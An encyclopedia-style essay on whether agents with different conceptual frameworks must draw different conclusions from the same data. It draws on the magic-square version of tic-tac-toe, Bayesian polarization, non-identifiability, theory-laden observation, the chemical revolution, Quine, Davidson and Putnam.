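# Must agents with different conceptual frameworks draw different conclusions from the same data?

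## The question and the distinctions it needs

A conceptual framework, which some writers call an "ontology" or "conceptual scheme", is the set of concepts, variables and candidate hypotheses an agent uses to describe and explain data. The agent may be a person, a research community or a computer program that learns. Philosophers, linguists and statisticians have argued for more than a century over whether agents with different frameworks must draw different conclusions from the same data. AI researchers have joined them because trained neural networks may not represent the world in human terms. Much of the argument depends on what counts as a conclusion and what counts as the same data.

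Different concepts can lead to identical conclusions, and a children's game is enough to show it. Two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, and neither may repeat a number already taken. Whoever first holds three numbers that sum to 15 wins. A player of this game thinks about sums. A player of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) thinks about lines on a grid. Now write the numbers into the grid:

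| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of this "magic square" sums to 15. For the games to be identical, no other three numbers in the square can sum to 15. *Game of Fifteen*, a set of class notes from the University of Kentucky, lists all the winning triples, and there are exactly eight, one for each line of the grid.

Strategy carries over too. The number 5 belongs to four triples, just as the centre square lies on four lines. Each even number belongs to three triples and sits in a corner, while 1, 3, 7 and 9 belong to two triples each and sit in the middle of a side. In a sample game from Epsilon Camp's *Three Games* (2015), Ashley takes 5, Betsy 3, Ashley 6, and Betsy 4, to stop Ashley completing 5 + 6 + 4. Ashley then takes 8. On the grid, that move blocks Betsy's bottom row and opens two lines for Ashley, one through 2 and one through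 1. Betsy can block only one, so she loses. A player who adds and a player who looks for lines must both choose 8 here, though they would give different reasons.

This agreement holds only for players who can work out every consequence, which real learners cannot do. *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* describes an experiment with three equivalent versions of noughts and crosses, in which people with a better representation learned faster and found more general forms of the winning strategy. Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2026), in *An application of procedural knowledge space theory*, analysed how 148 people played the number game. Models built on abstract tactics fitted best for those who already knew noughts and crosses, so past experience seems to have shaped how people played a game with the same underlying structure.

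The two players also differ when the rules change, which shows that two frameworks can agree completely on one problem and generalize from it differently. If the target is raised to 16, the player who adds carries on almost as before. There are still eight winning triples, but no number belongs to more than three of them. The centre square of the grid is on four lines, so no arrangement of the numbers can turn all eight triples into lines. If diagonals no longer count, the grid player adapts immediately, but the player who adds must memorise that 2 + 5 + 8 and 4 + 5 + 6 no longer win.

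### What can differ, and what counts as the same data

The two players use different variables, because one tracks totals and the other tracks positions. Agents can also differ in their categories. In *Science and Linguistics*, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf (1940) argued that languages divide nature differently. He reported, for example, that Hopi has one noun for everything that flies except birds, so an insect, an aeroplane and a pilot fall into a single class. Agents who share categories and variables may still consider different hypotheses, and detectives cannot accept an explanation they never thought of.

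Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization to others that fit its data equally well. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) altered the inductive bias of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, by changing how many of a planet's past positions it could use. The network fitted ellipses when it had a long record and computed forces when it had a short one.

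Standards of evidence can differ too. In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Jackson and Turnbull describe palaeobiologists who have the same Stegosaurus fossils but variously conclude that the plates and spikes on the dinosaur's back regulated heat, deterred attackers or helped the animals recognise one another. One scientist may care more about gaining true beliefs and another about avoiding false ones, or they may weigh simplicity against explanatory power differently. Conversation can supply a missing hypothesis fairly easily, but it is less clear what would remove a difference in standards, since each side will judge any proposed remedy by the standards it already has.

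"The same data" can mean the same raw signals, such as the light that reaches two telescopes, or the same description of those signals, such as a table of planetary positions. Two observers never receive quite the same signals, as the American philosopher Charles Peirce pointed out in drafts from 1872 and 1873, which an editor later collected as *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"*. Two astronomers who see the moon hide the same star record different facts because they observe from different places. Treating raw signals as shared is therefore an idealization, though often a harmless one.

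How the data are described makes a larger difference. Liu and colleagues compared giving a network a planet's position as continuous coordinates with giving it as labels for small intervals of space. With labels, neighbouring intervals start as unrelated symbols, and the network has to learn that they are close. Agents who receive data that has already been described share part of a framework from the start, so their agreement is weaker evidence of convergence between frameworks than agreement between agents who started from raw signals and chose their own descriptions.

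Two people who read the same document today may still bring different past experience to it. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, separates two sources of disagreement, different models of the world and different habits of reasoning. Two people with the same model may weigh grounds differently or stop considering alternatives at different points. Over time, these habits also influence which data each person seeks out, until their models differ too. Aligning their habits may then no longer be enough to bring them to agreement.

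### Four kinds of conclusion

Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the heavens and astronomers who put the sun there once made very similar predictions of where the planets would appear in the sky. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Dimensions of Disagreement* to show how much comparing forecasts can miss. The two groups would seem to agree on the probability of an eclipse on a given date, but they would disagree about what the heavens look like from outside.

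Oktar and colleagues separate divergence from misalignment. Divergence is a distance between beliefs. If S is the statement that the sun is at the centre, the divergence between agents A and B can be |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|, the gap between the probabilities they give it. Misalignment is a difference in how two agents represent a subject. Researchers usually measure it by asking each agent how similar various pairs of items are and correlating the answers. By design, this measure leaves out some differences. If one person's experience of red were another's experience of green, the two would still count as aligned as long as both judged red closer to purple than to green.

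For the question of whether frameworks divide agents, it helps to separate four kinds of conclusion:

- Predictions are probabilities for future observations. Two agents who give the same ones are in predictive agreement, as the astronomers nearly were.
- Conclusions about hidden causes concern the state or mechanism behind the observations, such as which body moves. Agents who hold the same view of it are in theoretical agreement.
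- The concepts used in explanation are what each agent explains with. The Earth is a planet for the sun-centred astronomer and not for the other, so even a shared word sorts the heavens differently.
- Decisions and values concern what to do and what matters.

Agreement of one kind is poor evidence of agreement of another. In a modern parallel to the astronomers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a neural network that predicted orbits accurately but implied a nonsensical law of force. Similarly, people can agree about causes but disagree about what to do, or the reverse. Oktar and colleagues imagine two people who agree that scientific research produces vaccines but disagree about whether vaccination should be compulsory, because only one of them trusts the research. They also imagine two people who both favour compulsory vaccination, although one believes vaccines come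 from science and the other from the pursuit of profit, because each trusts the institutions they have in mind.

The first pair would look aligned to anyone who asked only about the origin of vaccines, but questions about trust would have revealed the difference. Oktar and colleagues accept that if we could compare everything relevant in two minds that reason alike, and found them fully aligned, they would reach the same judgement. Even then, two minds that reach the same judgement need not be aligned, since the astronomers made the same predictions from different representations.

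In public policy, people can also share a model of the world and still want different things. Takahashi gives the example of the making of the European Union's AI Act, when all sides had access to the same benchmark results, civil society reports and industry assessments, but their conclusions ranged from prohibition to voluntary governance. Such differences arise partly from how much weight people give to distant consequences, and more data about those consequences would not by itself settle how much they should count.

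### Bayes' rule, latent variables and non-identifiability

Most of the mathematical work on the question uses agents whose beliefs come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these degrees credences; they are probabilities between 0 and 1. An agent's prior is its credence in a hypothesis before a piece of evidence arrives, and its posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule connects them:

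P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose Ann gives a climate hypothesis a prior of 0.2, and a commentator then endorses it. Ann thinks the commentator would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Her posterior is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Ben has the same prior and hears the same endorsement, but he believes the commentator tends to say the opposite of the truth, so his likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8. His posterior is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06. After a second, independent endorsement of the same kind, Ann reaches 0.8 and Ben falls below 0.02. Both apply the rule correctly, but they disagree about how the testimony relates to the truth. Oktar and colleagues use a case of this form to argue that polarization in response to shared data can be rational.

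Neither Ann nor Ben can observe the commentator's reliability directly. If they treated it as unknown and tried to estimate it, it would be a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity in an agent's model that helps explain the observations. They could then check the commentator's past statements against known facts, and their disagreement might shrink. In the example, each of them fixes the reliability in advance, so further endorsements only increase their disagreement.

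Under Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses make equally likely does not change the ratio of an agent's credences in them, so an agent who began twice as confident in one remains twice as confident in it. For example, Earth-centred astronomers held that the Earth was at rest and the stars were fairly near. Sun-centred astronomers held that the Earth moved but the stars were too far away for its motion to change how large they looked. Both views implied that stars would look the same size all year, as they did, and each side took this as confirmation.

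This is non-identifiability, in which several hidden states or models fit all possible data of a given kind equally well. Data of another kind may still distinguish them, as the cycle of Venus could distinguish theories that the apparent size of the stars could not. Takahashi uses the term more broadly, to include cases in which a finite amount of data has not yet ruled out all but one model. More data of the same kind may resolve those cases, but it cannot resolve non-identifiability in the strict sense. If a hypothesis has a prior of zero, no data of any kind can raise its probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior.

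### Four theses

One answer is that agents with different frameworks must draw different conclusions. Whorf comes close to this view in claiming that the same physical evidence does not lead all observers to the same picture of the universe "unless their linguistic backgrounds are similar, or can ..." The magic square is such a calibration, and it refutes the thesis without this exception for moves in a game. For the concepts used in explanation, the thesis is close to a truism at the outset, since agents with different concepts will explain things differently. Whether they still do so as they learn is an open question.

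A weaker thesis is that frameworks can divide agents permanently. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, defend permissivism, the view that perfectly rational people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence because evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a method of reasoning. Their opponents hold that any body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to a given proposition, and worry that permissivism would leave some disputes unresolvable in principle. Permissivism alone does not establish permanent division, because it concerns a fixed body of evidence, and two people may reasonably differ over today's evidence while next year's settles the matter. Titelbaum and Kopec also argue that, even if people working in isolation disagree, permissivism allows them to agree after comparing their reasoning. Permanent division needs a stronger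 reason, such as non-identifiability or hypotheses that one side has excluded from the start.

Jackson and Turnbull note that mathematicians and philosophers have shown that, under certain assumptions, agents with different priors will still converge eventually if they have enough time and shared observations. How far these results apply to agents with different frameworks depends on the assumptions, particularly on whether the agents already describe their observations in the same terms.

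The most ambitious thesis is that any competent learners will converge. Peirce wrote that any two minds which investigate a question independently, and carry the process far enough, will reach "an agreement which no further investigation will disturb". He limited this to investigation under appropriate rules, and conceded that anyone who investigates assumes the investigation will succeed. If the appropriate rules are simply whichever rules lead to agreement, the thesis is true by definition and predicts nothing, so a useful version must define competence without mentioning agreement. Some AI researchers entertain a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts and that very different learners will come to use them. This goes further than Peirce, who predicted a common answer to a question both minds were already asking, because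 it also covers the concepts they would use to ask it.

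## Arguments from philosophy and the history of science

The best-known case against Peirce's prediction of eventual agreement comes from philosophers who studied how scientists changed their minds. In the 1950s and 1960s several of them argued that a framework affects what a scientist sees, what a theory's words mean and which theory counts as better. If they were right, two groups could study the same evidence for ever and still not have enough in common to settle their dispute.

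### Theory-laden observation

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1965, first published in 1958), the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler believes that the Earth moves and the sun stands still, and Brahe believes the reverse. The same light enters their eyes, and each would draw a bright half-disc on the horizon. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing.

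Hanson argues that observers with different conceptual frameworks can see different things, rather than seeing the same thing and interpreting it differently. Interpreting is an activity, he says, and a person can be halfway through it, as Herodotus once was with his history of the Persian wars. But nobody is ever halfway through interpreting a line drawing of a cube when it seems to flip from a view from above to a view from below. The lines stay the same while their organization changes. Hanson concludes that "there is more to seeing than meets the eyeball". He also calls seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking, in a sentence that *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) identifies as the origin of the idea.

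This matters most when a dispute is about which records count as data. In another of Hanson's examples, two microbiologists look at one stained slide. One sees a cell organ, the Golgi body, and the other sees a clot left by bad staining. More slides of the same kind would not settle the dispute, because the two disagree about what the staining does. A different instrument, the electron microscope, had convinced most biologists by the mid-1950s that the organ was real.

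Hanson also limits his claim by saying that wherever two scientists see something differently, there must be a prior sense in which they see the same thing, or they would have nothing to discuss. Feser (2025) concludes that theory-laden observation does not by itself lead to relativism. The historical case of Kepler and Tycho supports this. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn puts the usual error in Tycho's planetary positions at about 4 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), less than half that of the best ancient observers. When Kepler's model of Mars, which he had built from circles, missed Tycho's positions by 8 minutes, he trusted the records and gave up the circles. Kepler believed the Earth moved and Tycho believed it was fixed, but Kepler could still use Tycho's tables because a position in the sky meant the same to both.

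A framework may do more harm through the hypotheses it leaves out. In *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025) restate Hanson's thesis in Bayesian terms. They treat a theory as a limit on which models an observer will consider, and reject the idea that it is simply a prior. As with a hypothesis whose prior is zero, no data can count in favor of an excluded model until the observer revises the limit.

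### Meaning, perception and standards

In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend separately described some rival theories as incommensurable. They took the word from geometry, where two lengths are incommensurable if no common unit measures both exactly, as with the side and diagonal of a square. Kuhn's version combined three claims that are easier to judge separately. The first is about perception and is close to Hanson's. Kuhn held that where a Newtonian sees a pendulum, an Aristotelian saw a falling weight held back by a string.

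The second claim is about meaning, and "planet" is again the example. Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose Earth-centred system lasted some fourteen centuries, applied the word to the sun. Nicolaus Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre in 1543, applied it to the Earth instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn later made such cross-classification central to his view. He held that a theory's basic kinds cannot overlap unless one contains the other. For example, no dog is a cat, though every dog is an animal. Ptolemy's astronomers therefore could not add the new "planet" to their vocabulary without replacing a whole group of terms they had learned together.

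Feyerabend thought that statements from incommensurable theories could neither confirm nor contradict each other, because their terms differ in meaning. To an Aristotelian, "the ball fell down" means that the ball moved towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled it. Feyerabend still thought experiments could favour one of two such theories, and his example was Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. In 1905 Albert Einstein used the theory that heat is molecular motion to predict that the grains' average squared displacement would grow in proportion to time. Jean Perrin soon confirmed this by measuring how far grains moved, which people could do even if they disagreed about what heat was. The older thermodynamics, which did without molecules, had no explanation for the motion. Wilhelm Ostwald, the most prominent chemist to doubt atoms, accepted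 them in 1909.

Kuhn's own experience also counts against a strong reading of the claim about meaning. As a graduate student he found Aristotle's physics absurd until he realised that the word translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other changes. He had learned to understand a framework he could not restate in modern terms. He later compared this to becoming bilingual, which requires no translation. The sociologist Harry Collins accepts that people can often work out a translation with enough effort, but points out that until they notice that they need one, the practical effect is the same as if none existed. Others deny that meanings shift that far. On a widespread view that McDowell (2025) examines, a word such as "gold" refers to the substance its users were in causal contact with, so people with opposed theories of gold can still be talking about the same thing.

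The third claim, about standards, is harder to answer, because better translation does not remove a difference in standards. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of mechanics to explain how bodies attract one another, and Newton's did not. On Kuhn's account, physicists who accepted Newton's theory stopped treating how attraction works as a proper question, until general relativity answered it. Kuhn thought that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", and that scientists on both sides of a revolution value accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness but weigh them differently.

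### Phlogiston and oxygen

Kuhn often illustrated his view with the chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century. Chemists in the tradition of the German Georg Ernst Stahl explained burning and rusting by phlogiston, a substance they believed metals and combustible materials gave off. They thought a metal that lost phlogiston became a powder called a calx. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier held that the metal became a calx by taking up a part of the air that he named oxygen.

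In August 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that scored four to five times better than ordinary air on his test for breathable air. He called it dephlogisticated air, meaning air without phlogiston. Lavoisier repeated the experiment and identified the same gas as the "pure air" he had expected. In 1783 Priestley heated lead calx in inflammable air (hydrogen), which he then took to be phlogiston. The gas disappeared and the calx turned back into lead, as he had predicted. Lavoisier answered that the calx had given up oxygen, which had combined with the hydrogen to form water. Priestley had collected the gas over water, where a little extra water would go unnoticed, but he found the water when he repeated the experiment over mercury.

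This did not end the dispute, because Henry Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory also implied that water would appear. He held that water was an element, inflammable air was water with added phlogiston, and Priestley's good air was water that lacked phlogiston.

| Experiment | Cavendish's explanation | Lavoisier's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A spark in a mixture of the two gases produces water | The phlogiston in one gas makes up for the lack of it in the other, and water remains | Hydrogen and oxygen combine |
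| Lead calx in hot inflammable air becomes metal | The calx takes phlogiston from the gas and leaves water | Oxygen from the calx combines with hydrogen |
| Steam over red-hot iron produces inflammable air | The iron gives phlogiston to the water | The iron takes oxygen from the water |

Algebra shows why the two columns correspond. If we ignore the proportions and write W for water and φ for phlogiston, Cavendish's good air is W − φ and his inflammable air is W + φ. Together they make 2W, which is water. For a metal M, Lavoisier's calx is M plus the good air, or M + (W − φ). Cavendish can regroup this as (M − φ) + W, a metal that has lost phlogiston and gained water. He saw that adding the good air was equivalent to removing phlogiston and adding water, and concluded that one could hardly decide between the two opinions by experiment.

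The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, agrees with Cavendish that the evidence did not settle the matter. Lavoisier's theory had failures too. It implied that all acids contain oxygen, but nobody could extract any from muriatic (hydrochloric) acid. It also traced the heat of burning to caloric, a weightless fluid that oxygen gas was supposed to release, but gunpowder burns without that gas around it. Chang lists more than twenty chemists and natural philosophers who stayed with phlogiston, remained undecided or rejected Lavoisier on new grounds. He finds their dissent reasonable because Lavoisier's arguments, though excellent, were not decisive. Chang thinks the lasting change was a slower shift towards treating all substances as combinations of stable parts that chemists could weigh, and phlogiston fitted badly into that picture.

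Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that Chang's list of dissenters means little without the total. In France, 45 authors had accepted the core of Lavoisier's system by 1789, 24 more supported it publicly in the 1790s, and 6 kept resisting. Three of the people on Chang's list had died by 1786, and another, Claude-Louis Berthollet, was Lavoisier's closest ally. Kusch also argues that the disagreement went deeper than Chang allows, because the two sides sometimes could not agree on what a competent experiment would produce. Each side used its theory to decide which result was correct, then judged the experimenter's skill by whether the experiment produced it. Priestley thought a careful chemist who turned a calx back into metal would always find some fixed air (carbon dioxide), while Lavoisier attributed any fixed air to impurities.

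German chemists found a way out of one such circle. In the early 1790s, defenders of phlogiston claimed that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen and that Lavoisier's samples must have absorbed water. In 1793 the Berlin chemist Sigismund Hermbstädt repeated the experiment many times before more than a dozen witnesses, including some of his opponents' students. He used calx that his opponents had sent him and offered them his own to test. His opponents' resistance collapsed within months. Kusch takes this to show that decisions about whom to trust, which he regards as good reasons, can settle questions that the measurements leave open. Klein (2014) adds a practical reason for Lavoisier's success: his system made chemistry easier to teach and discuss.

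Chang and Kusch disagree about how strong the reasons for conversion were, but the dispute ended neither in permanent division nor in a simple victory for one framework. Once the two sides exchanged materials, they agreed fairly quickly about what happened in the vessels. Chemists took longer to agree about causes, and they eventually accepted a theory that nobody had held in 1780. Later chemists kept oxygen as an element but abandoned both caloric and Lavoisier's account of acids.

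### Underdetermination and translation

Cavendish's remark that one could hardly choose between the two theories by experiment is an early statement of what philosophers call underdetermination. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the idea its broadest form, building on the work of the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two lines of thought that Duhem and Quine tended to treat as one.

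The first, holist underdetermination, starts from the fact that a theory yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions. If a prediction fails, the evidence alone does not show which assumption is wrong. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated. They kept Newton's law of gravity, assumed an unknown planet, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed, by about 43 seconds of arc a century, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to predict Neptune, proposed another unknown planet. No such planet existed, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until general relativity. In 1860, two astronomers could reasonably have disagreed about whether Mercury's orbit counted against Newton's law, but by 1920 this was much harder. Holist underdetermination therefore explains why disputes outlast the first contrary result, but it does not make them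 permanent.

The second line of argument, contrastive underdetermination, is that more than one theory may fit the evidence equally well. *Underdetermination in Science* gives the example of finding your balcony door open. You can't tell from that alone whether you forgot to close it, the wind blew it open or your wife opened it, but more evidence could help. Quine made the stronger claim that rival theories might fit every possible observation. This is non-identifiability applied to science as a whole. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue" raises a related difficulty for predictions.

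Some of these rivals differ only in their words. In a 1975 paper, Quine imagined swapping "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book contradicts the old one because it denies things the old one says about electrons, but only the labels have changed. Quine therefore counted two theories as real rivals only if no such reinterpretation of terms turns one into the other. The same test applies to frameworks that are claimed to divide their users permanently.

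Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation raises the opposite worry, that people who seem to agree may not. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", "attached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing cannot distinguish these, because wherever one is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "is the same as", and could always do so in a way that preserves the original guess. Quine concluded that translators could write manuals that fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict with one another. He thought that even all the physical facts together would not make one of them correct.

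Philosophers still dispute Quine's indeterminacy thesis. Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the way words combine narrows the choice of translation, because speakers who apply "white gavagai" to a white animal but not to a brown one with a white foot are treating the whole animal as the unit. Even if Quine was right, the consequences for predictions are small, because the linguist and the speakers expect the same things to happen when a rabbit runs past, whichever translation manual is in use. Indeterminacy does make it hard to establish whether two agents have the same concepts or different ones.

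### Rival astronomies

The dispute over how the planets move shows how new observations can break an apparently permanent tie between theories. Ptolemy had Venus move on a small circle between the Earth and the sun, with the circle's centre always in line with the sun. Venus would then never pass behind the sun, and an observer on Earth would see at most a crescent, because the sun lights the side of Venus that faces it. If Venus circles the sun, it should look small and almost round on the far side of the sun, then grow into a large, thin crescent as it approaches the Earth. Galileo saw this whole cycle through his telescope in 1610.

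The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement, but not Tycho's Earth-centred system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth. Observations of Venus could not distinguish Tycho's system from Copernicus's. If p, s and e are the positions of a planet, the sun and the Earth, the view of the planet from Earth depends only on p − e, which equals (p − s) + (s − e). Tycho and Copernicus could agree on both terms, and differed only about whether s or e is fixed. The two systems would therefore predict the same planetary positions as seen from Earth, however precisely astronomers measured them.

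If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year. Tycho found no such shift and took this as support for a fixed Earth. In the 1720s James Bradley found a different yearly shift, of about 20 seconds of arc, caused by the Earth's motion across the path of incoming starlight. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the shift that Tycho had looked for. It was about a third of a second of arc, nearly two hundred times smaller than the error in Tycho's best star positions.

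A follower of Tycho could still have explained Bessel's result by supposing that the stars swing round once a year along with the sun. Few people were tempted to, because long before 1838 most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. Newton had explained the motions of the planets, moons and comets by one law, and under that law the massive sun could not circle the light Earth. Astronomers' agreement that the Earth moves therefore depended on a shared standard, that one law for many motions is better than a separate rule for each. Astronomers who cared only about predicting positions would have had no reason to choose between the two systems.

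### Rival readings of quantum mechanics

Physics in the 1920s produced two frameworks that looked even less alike. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg described atoms by arrays of numbers, one for each possible jump between two states, and avoided any picture of what an electron does in between. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger described them by a continuous wave, ψ. Both gave the right energies for hydrogen. Within months Schrödinger showed how to calculate Heisenberg's arrays from waves. If ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are a complete set of waves and Q stands for an operation such as "multiply by position", then the entry in row m and column n is

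Q_mn = ∫ ψ_m*(x) Q ψ_n(x) dx

John von Neumann later gave a general proof that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics are versions of one mathematical structure. As with the magic square, physicists with very different pictures and habits of calculation had the same theory of what experiments would show. Once they knew this, they could use whichever version made a problem easier.

The proof left them divided about what the mathematics describes. According to the family of views named after Niels Bohr's Copenhagen, an electron has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1952 David Bohm proposed that every particle always has one, and that the wave guides it. For a single particle of mass m the velocity is

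v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and Im takes the imaginary part. If particles start out distributed in space with density |ψ|², this equation keeps them so, and |ψ|² is the distribution that the Copenhagen view uses to predict measurements. In the famous experiment in which electrons pass a screen with two slits, both views predict the same stripes on the detector. Bohm's particles each go through one slit, while on the Copenhagen view it makes no sense to ask which.

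Swapping words does not remove this difference, so this example passes Quine's test better than wave and matrix mechanics do. The two views' predictions match only under an assumption about how particles are distributed. Some physicists who favour Bohm's approach have suggested that particles may once have had a different distribution, in which case the predictions would differ, but nobody has found such a case. Louis de Broglie presented a theory much like Bohm's in 1927 and soon gave it up under criticism. The physicist and philosopher James Cushing argued in a 1994 book that physicists could well have adopted it as the standard view if events had gone a little differently. If he is right, the order in which ideas arrive can affect which theory of hidden causes a community accepts, even when it does not affect the community's predictions.

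### Davidson against conceptual schemes

The argument so far has assumed that the idea of two people having different conceptual frameworks makes sense. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, denied that it does in the radical form that relativists need. He began by tying schemes to languages. People who speak different languages may share a scheme if each can translate the other, so two different schemes would require two languages that can't be translated into each other. The failure of translation could be total or partial.

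In the case of total failure, where we cannot translate any of the noises that some creatures make, Davidson asks what would show that the noises are speech. To treat them as speech, we must credit the creatures with detailed beliefs and intentions, and he doubts that we could identify these without understanding any of their words. A chain in which we translate Saturnian and the Saturnians translate Plutonian does not help, because we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating.

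A relativist may reply that a language is anything that stands in the right relation to the world or to experience, whether or not we can translate it. Davidson considers two such relations. The first is organizing the world. But a person can organize a closet only by arranging the things in it, and a language that arranges the same things as ours shares a good deal with ours, even if it lacks some of our words. The second is fitting experience, which a language or the theory its speakers hold might do. Davidson argues that fitting all possible experience adds nothing to being true. A different scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he thinks we cannot separate the idea of truth from that of translation. Our best account of truth, from the logician Alfred Tarski, requires a theory of truth for a language to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if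 and only if snow is white", and writing the second half requires translating the German sentence quoted in the first.

Partial failure of translation seems more modest, since we could describe the differences with the words that do translate. Davidson replies with a sailing example. A ketch goes by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Your friend may have mistaken the boat, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that the word is different and the belief is correct. With a complete stranger, we know neither what the words mean nor what the person believes, and can work out one only by making assumptions about the other. We have to start by supposing that most of the stranger's beliefs are true by our own standards. Davidson regards this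 principle of charity, as philosophers call it, as unavoidable: "if we want to understand others, we must count them right in most matters."

Nothing forces us to call any remaining disagreement a difference in concepts rather than a difference in opinion. Davidson does not conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because he says that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly say that they are the same.

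Critics have attacked nearly every step of Davidson's argument. Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that Davidson infers what could exist from what we could recognise. Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand much of what adults think, and one of them might use Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing there to understand. Kuhn's comparison with bilingual speakers casts doubt on the first step, because someone may learn a second language fully and still be unable to express parts of it in their native language. Davidson replies that Kuhn himself described lost sciences in modern English, but describing a framework with examples and commentary is easier than translating its sentences one by one.

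Charity is also open to dispute. Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that an interpreter should attribute beliefs that it would make sense for the other person to have, which may include many false ones. Someone interpreting a medieval astronomer, for example, should expect him to believe that the sun goes round the Earth. And even if Davidson is right about interpretation, the interpreter partly creates the agreement that charity produces, so it is weak evidence that two people reached the same view independently. His argument is most convincing against the idea of two complete systems of thought with nothing in common. It allows the local differences that matter in the cases above, since he accepts that people can identify particular failures of translation when most of the translation succeeds.

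### Popper and Putnam

Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion about communication without relying on Davidson's theory of meaning. In "The Myth of the Framework", the title essay of a 1994 collection, he attacks the belief that rational and fruitful discussion requires shared basic assumptions. He accepts that a wide gap makes discussion harder, but thinks it also makes it more valuable, because a challenge from outside exposes assumptions that colleagues never question. He attributes the beginnings of Greek science partly to contact between cultures. On this view, people can always criticise their framework and move to a wider one, although the new one will have limits too.

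Popper judges how fruitful a discussion is by how much the participants learn from it. He retells a story from Herodotus in which King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what it would take for them to eat their fathers' bodies. Darius also asked some Indians, who ate their fathers' bodies, what it would take for them to burn them. Both groups were horrified. Popper thinks such a meeting may be worthwhile even if nobody changes sides, because each group discovers that its custom is not a law of nature. His argument is a reply to the claim that frameworks prevent understanding, but it gives no reason to expect agreement, especially about how to live.

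The American philosopher Hilary Putnam took a different kind of case in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987). Imagine a world that contains three individuals, a, b and c, and ask how many objects there are. One person answers three. Another follows certain Polish logicians in counting every sum of objects as an object too, and finds seven:

a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c

A collection of n individuals contains n objects if only the individuals count, or 2ⁿ − 1 if every combination of them also counts as an object. Putnam thought both answers were correct, each within its own way of using "object", and denied that anything in the world itself makes one more correct than the other. He called this conceptual relativity.

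The two people disagree in words, but it is hard to find anything else they disagree about. Suppose a is red and b is black. The second person says that some object is partly red and partly black. The first denies this, but can restate the point as "there is a red object and there is a black object". With such translations, both can answer every question about where the colours are, and they will predict the same experiences. A follower of Davidson would say that they simply use "object" differently, like the friend with the yawl. Putnam replied that there is no further, neutral sense of "object" in which either could be right. Evan Thompson's *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* argues that Putnam's wider position does depend on the idea of a conceptual scheme and is unsatisfactory for that reason. The counting case does little to settle whether frameworks must divide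 people, because it shows that two agents can go on dividing a situation into different objects indefinitely without disagreeing about what it contains.

### Independent discovery

People working apart have repeatedly made the same discoveries, which should be rare if frameworks determined conclusions. In a 1922 article, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed natural selection, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both calculated the position of Neptune.

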